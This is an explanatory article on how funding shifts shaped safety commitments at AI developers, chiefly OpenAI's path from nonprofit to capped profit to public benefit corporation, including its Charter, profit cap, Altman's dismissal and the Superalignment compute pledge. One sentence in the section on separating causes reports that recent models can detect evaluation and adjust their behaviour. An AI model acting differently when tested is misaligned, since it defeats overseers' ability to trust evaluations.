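# How changes of funding have affected safety commitments at AI organisations

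## Who pays for AI development, and what counts as a safety commitment

AI organisations are the companies, charities and research groups that build advanced AI systems or study their risks. Over the past decade, many have changed funding sources, moving between donations, venture capital, large technology companies, government contracts and the stock market. Many have also made safety commitments, or stated obligations to limit harm from AI. A commitment may cover how a developer tests its models, who controls the company, or what customers may do with the product.

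Opinions differ on how funding affects safety commitments. Anthropic's founders believe that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the company's governance. On that view, safety work depends on investment. Weiss (2026) is more sceptical in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, arguing that investors and commercial partners gain influence by supplying things a young company cannot survive without, and that formal safeguards often fail to contain that influence.

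### Why donations ran short

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In a later account of its history, OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash donations, plus cloud computing credits and discounts worth at least $100 million. By 2019 its leaders estimated that they would have to raise around $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), about seventy times the cash donated. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI published this account while arguing for a new corporate structure, so it had a reason to stress how little donations could fund.

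Independent estimates also show costs rising. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated what developers had spent on chips, energy, cloud rental and staff for the most computationally demanding models. It found that the cost had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), which amounts to a roughly eightyfold increase over five years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, more recently estimated that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year.

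The price of a single training run also understates developers' costs, because they spend far more on experiments than on the final run. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which Epoch AI attributed only about $500 million to the final training of released models. Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, on Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

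Competition for staff added to the pressure. Startups attract researchers partly by paying them in shares that may become very valuable, and a charity has no shares to give. OpenAI (2019) listed this disadvantage and the cost of computing among its reasons for creating a for-profit arm. Both pressures are weaker for small groups that test other developers' models or write about policy, and these groups can still fund themselves through donations.

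### What each kind of funder can do

A donor owns no part of the organisation and usually has no vote in it. Donors influence it mainly by attaching conditions to their gifts. The recipient of a restricted gift may spend it only on a stated purpose, such as a particular research programme. A donor who gives year by year can also decline to renew.

Venture investors buy shares in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to return enough to cover the cost of the whole portfolio. They commonly negotiate board seats and a veto over certain decisions. Weiss considers staged financing, in which investors release money in rounds, at least as important. A company that is running low on money must satisfy its investors before it gets more. It can look elsewhere, but other investors will wonder why the existing ones refused.

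Weiss gives a stylised example of the effect. In it, a board that cares only about society's interest controls a startup with one product. A safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 points. The startup's investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless the startup releases the product immediately without the feature.

- If the product without the feature is worth 5, the board gives in, because closure would yield 0. Society gets 5 where it could have had 15.
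- If the product without the feature is worth −5, the board lets the company close. Society loses the 5 that the safer version would have brought.
- If it is worth −15, the threat changes nothing, since even the safer version would do net harm and the board would release neither.

In the first case the board keeps all its formal powers and acts in good faith, yet the safety feature still disappears. The company in that example cannot raise money elsewhere, but some AI companies can. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's guide to recent venture deals, describes sought-after founders who have cut back investors' vetoes, for instance by letting investors block a sale of the company only if it would return less than a set multiple of the money invested.

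Cloud companies, which rent out computing power from data centres, became the most important funders of the leading developers. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) drew on internal documents obtained from five companies. According to public reports, Microsoft had by then invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Much of this money was due to return to the investors. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested.

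Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares, so they must get their leverage in other ways. FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships included consultation rights. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud, which gives the partner a direct stake in release dates. Staff also warned that exclusivity terms and technical barriers could make it hard for a developer to change supplier. The cloud companies are less dependent on the developers. One noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. The FTC was studying competition, and its findings show that these means of influence exist, but not that anyone used them against a safety measure.

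A government usually pays for AI development as a customer and influences developers through its contracts. A contract sets out what the government may do with a model, and its terms can conflict with the developer's usage policy, which is the developer's own rules for customers. Unlike a private customer, a government can also make laws and exclude a supplier from public work.

Most public shareholders have little say individually, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and to pay staff in shares, and it attracts activist investors who press for changes in management. The consumer goods company Unilever faced this kind of pressure after the independent board of its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to end ice cream sales by its Israeli licensee. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026)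 recounts how several US state pension funds sold their Unilever securities and an activist investor intervened, while the company lost billions of dollars in market value.

### Legal forms and who can enforce them

Organisations have tried to limit these pressures by choosing unusual legal forms. How much protection a form gives depends largely on who can sue or otherwise step in when managers ignore its requirements.

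**Nonprofit control** means that a charity's board has the final say over a business, typically because it can appoint and remove the business's directors. A charity has no shareholders to sue on its behalf. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities. Those of California and Delaware oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, and either could have blocked the company's restructuring, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. Attorneys general rarely use this power. Weiss cites the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who say enforcement is often weak because attorneys general have few resources for it.

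**Capped profit** is the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment and gave any excess to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The cap was set in private agreements with investors, and the nonprofit was the natural party to enforce it because it would receive any excess. Weiss doubts that caps change behaviour much. A cloud company may care more about early access to technology than about its return on the shares, and an investor whose returns are capped has less reason to accept lower profits now in exchange for a safer and more valuable company later.

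**A public benefit corporation** is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over this balancing duty. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Listing would therefore lower the minimum stake in a $100 billion company from $2 billion to $2 million.

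Even if a shareholder meets that requirement, the test for directors is lenient. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public purpose every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require more. Weiss adds that directors of ordinary Delaware companies can already put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value. The form therefore permits directors to protect the public more than it obliges them to.

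Some companies add a mission guardian, a person or body that investors don't control and that has the power to put the mission above profit. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy, rather than a legal form, linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A framework may include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if safeguards are not ready. The developer generally writes the policy, runs the tests and interprets the results. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated the accountability of such voluntary commitments as "failing" because no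 outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty when a developer revised them. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. According to Rost, it introduced the first mandatory incident reports for the most advanced models but gave no one the power to decide whether a company may release such a model.

### Kinds of commitment and what becomes of them

Safety commitments fall into three broad groups. Safety practices are things a developer does to its models or requires of their users, such as testing whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, or setting usage policies. Governance structures determine who makes decisions. In 2019, for example, OpenAI allowed only a minority of its nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake in the business. Publication norms are an organisation's practices on what research, models and safety results it makes public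 and when, such as releasing safety test results with each new model.

The groups of commitments can change independently. A company may keep an independent board while shortening its testing, or lose the board and continue testing as before. Changes in publication norms are harder to interpret than changes in the other groups, because a company that publishes less may be hiding unwelcome results or withholding methods that others might misuse.

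After a change of funding, an organisation has *kept* a commitment if the obligation is at least as demanding as before and staff still act on it. It has *weakened* the commitment if the obligation remains but with a lower standard, wider exceptions or more discretion for managers. It has *replaced* the commitment if it has withdrawn the old obligation and adopted another for the same purpose, and *dropped* it if nothing has taken its place. Replaced and dropped commitments can be hard to tell apart. For example, a developer might exchange a promise to pause for a promise to publish a report on the risks. Both promises address dangerous models, but only the first would stop a release, so the original commitment has arguably been dropped rather than replaced.

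An organisation may have kept a commitment without ever having to give anything up for it. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until a model reaches the danger threshold, and a ban on military uses requires none until a military customer makes an offer. A commitment is tested if the organisation has at some point lost money, time or a customer by honouring it. Honouring a commitment despite such a loss is much better evidence of its strength than keeping it for a long time without one.

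### Separating money from other causes

When a developer relaxes a safety rule after taking new investment, it is hard to tell whether the investment was the cause, because government policy was changing over the same period. OpenAI announced its plan to restructure in December 2024. The following month a US executive order revoked earlier federal requirements on AI safety, and in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. A company that softened its policies that spring could have been responding to investors, governments, or both.

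The models were also changing. Rost notes that recent systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A test designed for earlier models may then reveal little, so a developer, whoever funded it, could have a sound technical reason to replace the test. Competition is another possible explanation, since a developer that relaxes its standards can release sooner, which puts pressure on rivals to follow. But competition is hard to separate entirely from funding. Rivals can race only because investors pay for the computing, and a company that falls behind will find it harder to raise its next round.

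A change of funding may also result from a decision the organisation has already made. Leaders who have decided to sell products will look for investors who approve, and that decision then explains both the new money and what happens to the earlier safety commitments.

The small number of organisations makes the effects of funding harder to identify. Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic because two firms are too few to show what is peculiar to each. Rost, who compared six arrangements for governing AI, thinks six are enough to suggest patterns but too few to establish causes.

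The case that funding caused a change is stronger if the funder asked for the change or made it a condition of payment, and if the change served that funder in particular. It is weaker if rivals with no new funding did the same thing at the same time. Occasionally an organisation says that money was the reason. OpenAI, for example, says in its own history that it built its first product because, by 2020, it had to show that it could earn revenue in order to raise more capital. The agreements that might settle the matter are mostly private. Even the FTC, which had the legal power to demand them, redacted parts of its passages on cloud companies' consultation rights before publishing its report.

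## OpenAI from donations to capped profit, 2015 to 2024

A group of researchers and technology investors founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as helping humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The donors included OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk; its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman; the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel; and Amazon's cloud business. The funders committed $1 billion, but OpenAI later reported receiving $137 million in cash.

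The founders promised openness in fairly loose terms. They would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world, but they did not promise to release every model. They may also have attached a safety condition from the start. The copy of the announcement in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day, includes the aim of distributing AI as broadly "as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". In those early years, OpenAI said more precisely on its website that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but expected to withhold some technology on safety grounds.

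Much of what happened next became public through a later lawsuit. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had turned a charity to private gain. The court dismissed his claims in 2026, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but most of the people involved gave sworn accounts for the trial. Many of them had a stake in the outcome, and Musk had by then founded a competitor, xAI.

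In August 2017 an OpenAI system beat an elite human player at a video game. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became chief scientist, testified that the win convinced the founders they would "need a big computer" to go further. They discussed for-profit structures that might pay for it. Musk did not object to the idea, but he insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered Sutskever's testimony. The other founders refused these terms. Brockman testified that Musk cut off his quarterly donations to pressure them, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk left the board in February 2018.

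GeekWire put Musk's total contribution at $38 million to $44 million, more than a quarter of the cash OpenAI reported raising. Musk gave the court a different account of his motives, saying he had deliberately chosen a nonprofit for the public good. On either account, OpenAI depended heavily on one donor and still faced a funder's demands even though its funding was charitable.

### The Charter

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published its Charter, a four-part statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission.

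In the first part, on who should benefit, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need substantial resources, and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. A charity's directors already have a duty to its purpose, so this passage mattered most as a warning to future investors.

In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions.

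Honouring that promise would have cost investors a great deal, since OpenAI would have stopped competing just as AGI came within reach. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to AGI, and no outsider could invoke the clause. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI repeated the promise when it took its first investment in 2019, saying it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation even if investors received less or nothing. It cited the clause again in 2023. OpenAI never announced that a rival had met the condition, so the commitment was never tested. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 no longer contained it. By then OpenAI had several well-funded competitors and much more to lose by stepping aside, but the parts of its reasoning that Euronews quoted are about how AGI's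 power is distributed, not about money.

The technical leadership section of OpenAI's Charter argued that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic's founders later reasoned in much the same way. If an organisation must lead to make AI safe, and leading costs billions, then fundraising becomes part of the safety plan, and managers can defend almost any investment as serving the mission.

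The last part of the Charter, on cooperation, says that OpenAI was then publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This gives a standard for judging what OpenAI did later, because the Charter allowed it to publish less for reasons of safety and security and did not mention commercial reasons.

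### The profit cap and Microsoft's investment

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into OpenAI LP, a capped-profit partnership that the nonprofit's board controlled. The paperwork that investors and employees signed began with a warning, in a large purple box, that the duty to the Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. These terms were strong by venture capital standards. OpenAI also promised at the time that its day-to-day work would not change and that it would focus on research, not commercial products.

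The table shows how the hundredfold cap for first-round investors would have divided the profits from a $10 million stake.

| Total profit earned by the stake | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The nonprofit receives only what the investment returns above $1 billion. To reach that amount in ten years, the investment would have to grow by about 58% a year. If it returned less, the investor would do as well as in an ordinary company, and the cap would not change what the investor wanted from management. TechCrunch suggested at the time that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have attracted investors just as well. OpenAI defended its cap as matching the risk, and said that AGI would generate "orders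 of magnitude more value" than the company would owe to investors and staff.

The hundredfold cap did not apply to every investor. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each one, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Microsoft, which became by far the largest investor, was not part of the first round. It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, Quartz (2026) reported from the trial.

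The trial also revealed Microsoft's terms. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on the $13 billion invested, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) and other coverage of the testimony. That is a cap of about seven times the investment, but a footnote provided for the figure to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would bring it to about $191 billion after four increases.

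David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay everyone's capped returns in full. The nonprofit's capped share was about 2.2% of this, or $6.08 billion, which was 100 times the $60.8 million at which the parties valued the intellectual property it had contributed. The nonprofit would collect the "residual", the excess that the cap was supposed to send to humanity, only after all the capped returns had been paid. According to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, Schizer pointed out that each annual increase for investors would come out of this residual. If the 20% increase applied to the whole $275 billion, the threshold would pass $570 billion after four years.

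Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour for an opinion based on facts they supplied. He thought the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in his testimony that the investment could just as easily have returned nothing. They can both be right, since a risky investment deserves a high potential return, but a limit that grows by 20% a year restrains investors much less than a fixed one.

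OpenAI had presented the cap as a safety measure as well as a way to share wealth. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), the company said the cap removed the incentive to pursue profit without limit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The month before, Microsoft's board had received the memo with the 20% increases. OpenAI thus weakened the commitment while still citing it publicly, and it dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

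Money was clearly the cause. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported Altman's testimony that OpenAI could raise the amount it needed only through a for-profit structure. The later changes directly benefited the funders. The nonprofit's board also consented. Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, a director with close ties to Musk, voted for the 2023 agreement that Musk later challenged in court.

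Microsoft gained commercial rights and influence as well as a financial return. In 2019 it became the preferred partner for commercialising OpenAI's technology short of AGI. Fortune (2019) reported that Brockman insisted OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. By 2023 Microsoft had an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could sell its own. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected commercialisation.

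The early agreements gave Microsoft no rights to AGI, which limited how far a commercial partner could profit from the systems that most worried OpenAI's founders. Reports of the trial disagree about when this exclusion ended. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft gained rights to AGI in the 2025 restructuring, while Luciano-Adams reports that it gained them in the 2023 agreement.

### From open release to a closed report

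It would be easy to assume that OpenAI became secretive because it took investors' money. The dates only partly support this.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of text, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale, and it quoted the Charter's passage on publishing less. OpenAI had no investors at the time, and its new corporate structure came 25 days later. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and studied how people used them. It released the full model in November 2019, about four months after Microsoft invested, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

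The order of events does not rule out money as an influence, because OpenAI's leaders had wanted investment for some time. The founders had been discussing for-profit structures since 2017. When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, its policy director, Jack Clark, told TechCrunch that it had been talking to those involved for more than a year, so the planning began before the Charter. Still, OpenAI had no product for GPT-2 to compete with, and it gave the model away nine months after first withholding it. Concern about misuse explains the decision to withhold GPT-2 better than a plan to sell it does.

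In May 2020, OpenAI published a research paper that described GPT-3 in detail, including its size and training data, but it never released the model itself. From June it offered access through an interface that let customers send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receive a reply. OpenAI said it chose this approach because selling access would help pay for its research, the model was too expensive for most people to run, and the company could cut off users who misused it.

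The last reason is a real safety advantage, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after releasing them. But OpenAI listed revenue among its reasons too, and by then it needed sales to attract more capital. Also in 2020, it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Licensing the model to several careful partners would have done as much to prevent misuse.

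In March 2023, two months after Microsoft's $10 billion investment, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that omitted the model's size, hardware, training method and data. The company cited both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason at the time, but he expected safety to become more important later.

OpenAI was now withholding research partly to protect its commercial position, which went beyond what the Charter had allowed and is hard to reconcile with its early promise not to keep information private for private benefit. But it also published a long account of GPT-4's risks and of the tests that outside experts had run on the model, consistent with the Charter's prediction that sharing safety research would become more important. OpenAI weakened its norm of publishing capabilities research in steps,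 first for safety, then for safety and revenue, and finally for reasons in which competition came first.

### The board dismisses Sam Altman

Nobody had lost anything through the nonprofit's control over the business until 17 November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four directors voted for the dismissal and none against. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, one of the four, testified that she had originally thought the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that the structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed.

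The directors complained about Altman's honesty more than about any particular product. In its public statement, the board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, one of the four, testified that there was no single cause but a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever, also a director, had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely.

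Some of the evidence concerned safety procedures. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared one model to skip this review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). On this evidence, the nonprofit's board used its power for the intended purpose when it dismissed Altman, though his defenders dispute its judgement of him.

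The board reversed itself within five days. No one had the legal power to overrule it, but staff, Microsoft and the other investors could make its decision unworkable.

By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter also alleged that the board had said destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. That would be a strange position for a company, but a charity whose first duty was to humanity could in principle have taken it. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter. He told the court that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary".

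On 18 November, the day after the dismissal, Nadella had lawyers prepare a new company to take in the departing staff, and Microsoft later offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the mission, because it made a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

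Her account adds to Weiss's example of a board that gives in because the alternative is closure. In that example, refusing the investor's demand at least stops an unsafe product. OpenAI's directors could not count on that, because if they had held firm and the staff had left, the same people would probably have built the same technology inside Microsoft, without the Charter, the cap or the nonprofit. The board's willingness to let the company fail was its strongest source of leverage, but acting on it would have removed the safeguards without stopping the work.

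Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that, after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. The sale was set to proceed again once Altman returned. The Information reported that the buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, possibly more. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although former staff and other investors could sell too.

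It is unclear how much the sale motivated the letter. Employees were also losing leaders many of them trusted, for reasons the board barely explained, and they might have rebelled even without shares to sell. But shares gave almost everyone at OpenAI a financial interest in the chief executive's return, which staff of the original charity would not have had. Outside investors shared that interest. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive could have lost their whole investment, and Fortune (2023) reported that one of the venture firms had helped draft the staff petition.

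Nadella gave the court a less flattering explanation of the board's defeat. He said he had been unable to get a straight answer about why it had dismissed Altman, and he called the affair "amateur city". A board that had prepared its case and explained it to staff and Microsoft might have done better. The criticism is fair, but such a board would still have faced financial pressure, because it would have needed staff to stay at a company whose share sale was in doubt when Microsoft had offered them jobs.

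Microsoft also influenced who replaced Toner, McCauley and Sutskever on the board. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views on replacements. He opposed two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI later appointed. He proposed mostly business leaders because, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Nadella said that the board could have ignored him, and Bret Taylor, who became its chair, testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors.

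OpenAI's nonprofit kept its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the crisis weakened that power in practice because it showed that staff and Microsoft together could reverse a dismissal. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

### The promise of computing for Superalignment

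In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Because the pledge included a figure, outsiders could in principle check whether OpenAI kept it. Compute, meaning processing power on specialised chips, was OpenAI's scarcest resource, so the pledge looked like a substantial commitment.

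Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Goldman (2024) reported the closure on 17 May. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The best account of what the Superalignment team received is *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They all said that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to them, OpenAI never set aside the promised share, and the team instead received a much smaller one through the ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Senior managers routinely refused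 the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews.

That finding is less decisive than it appears, because OpenAI had given itself four years to provide the computing. One source told Kahn that the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant equal amounts each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the computing in the final year. By the time the team closed, it would have been due a little over 4% of the July 2023 total on an equal schedule, or almost nothing on one weighted towards the end. OpenAI has not published how much it delivered, and the reported trial testimony does not include a figure.

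OpenAI may not have technically missed its target by May 2024. But managers who intended to meet it would probably not have kept refusing requests from a team whose share of computing was so far below 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team and abandoned the pledge with three years left, as soon as honouring it would have taken computing from other projects.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said that it became worse after the November crisis, and Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever's absence had left the team without anyone influential enough to secure computing power for it. Another said that the team had lacked computing power from the beginning. The majority's account would mean that the failed dismissal damaged a safety practice as well as the board, while the other source's account would mean that OpenAI's leaders had never given the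 pledge much priority.

Funding played a less direct role here than it did with the profit cap. None of Kahn's sources described Microsoft or any other investor asking OpenAI to cut the team's computing power, and the refusals came from OpenAI's own executives. But those executives were dividing a limited supply between safety research and work that could bring in customers and further investment. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" fits this explanation. Altman and Brockman responded that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes, and described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. This approach does not seem to replace the old programme, because OpenAI had asked the team to work out how to control systems far more capable than any it could then test.

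Shares, which had helped OpenAI recruit researchers, also made it harder for outsiders to learn what had happened. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, some because they feared losing equity. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never used it, and the company would change its paperwork. Even if it was never used, the provision gave OpenAI a way to discourage researchers from reporting broken safety promises.

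Late in 2024, OpenAI closed a second safety team, AGI Readiness, where Campbell worked on the risks of AGI, including the concentration of power in a few companies. Campbell testified that staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she saw none that would let her continue the work, and she left. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI also shortened its official mission statement that year. Willison (2026) compared successive versions in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that the 2024 text no longer mentioned safety.

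## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, 2024 to 2026

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It said investors were willing to back the company, but at the scale it now needed they wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That restriction was the 2019 structure's main protection, because it left directors answerable to the mission alone. Since OpenAI itself cited investors' demands, there is little doubt that the need for funding prompted the plan.

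The nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for shares. The new company would have run the business, while the nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more say over AI development than any other minority shareholder.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block the plan, so its opponents wrote to them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two AI policy groups, pointed out that Altman had told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI's governance safeguards were important. In *An Open Letter*, the campaign asked why they had become obstacles by 2024. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent California a separate petition in April 2025. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused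 the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

OpenAI had already conceded the main point before it sent that reply, announcing on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, later described it as a response to "engagement and prompting" by her and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

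OpenAI kept its plan to remove the profit cap. Altman told staff that a cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". In December OpenAI had given investors' preferences as the reason. The two explanations are compatible, because investors who can choose among several promising companies have little reason to accept a limit on their returns from one.

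OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. It renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. The table compares the new structure with the earlier one and the first plan.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | Company's own board | Company's own board, which the nonprofit appoints |
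| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never; directors balance the two | In safety and security decisions |
| Profits above the cap | Go to the nonprofit | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| What attorneys general can oversee | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Only the separate charity | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |

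### Who appoints and removes directors

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's statement of no objection set out the conditions for OpenAI's recapitalization in very similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives Delaware's main conditions.

The nonprofit holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum doesn't call this power "sole". Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the nonprofit may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that these other shareholders could use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

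They would find this hard at present. The nonprofit holds 26% of the shares, so if it opposed them, they would need the votes of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, so the other investors and employees, with 47% between them, could not reach two-thirds without either Microsoft or the nonprofit. If the company issues more shares, the nonprofit's percentage will fall unless it buys some of them.

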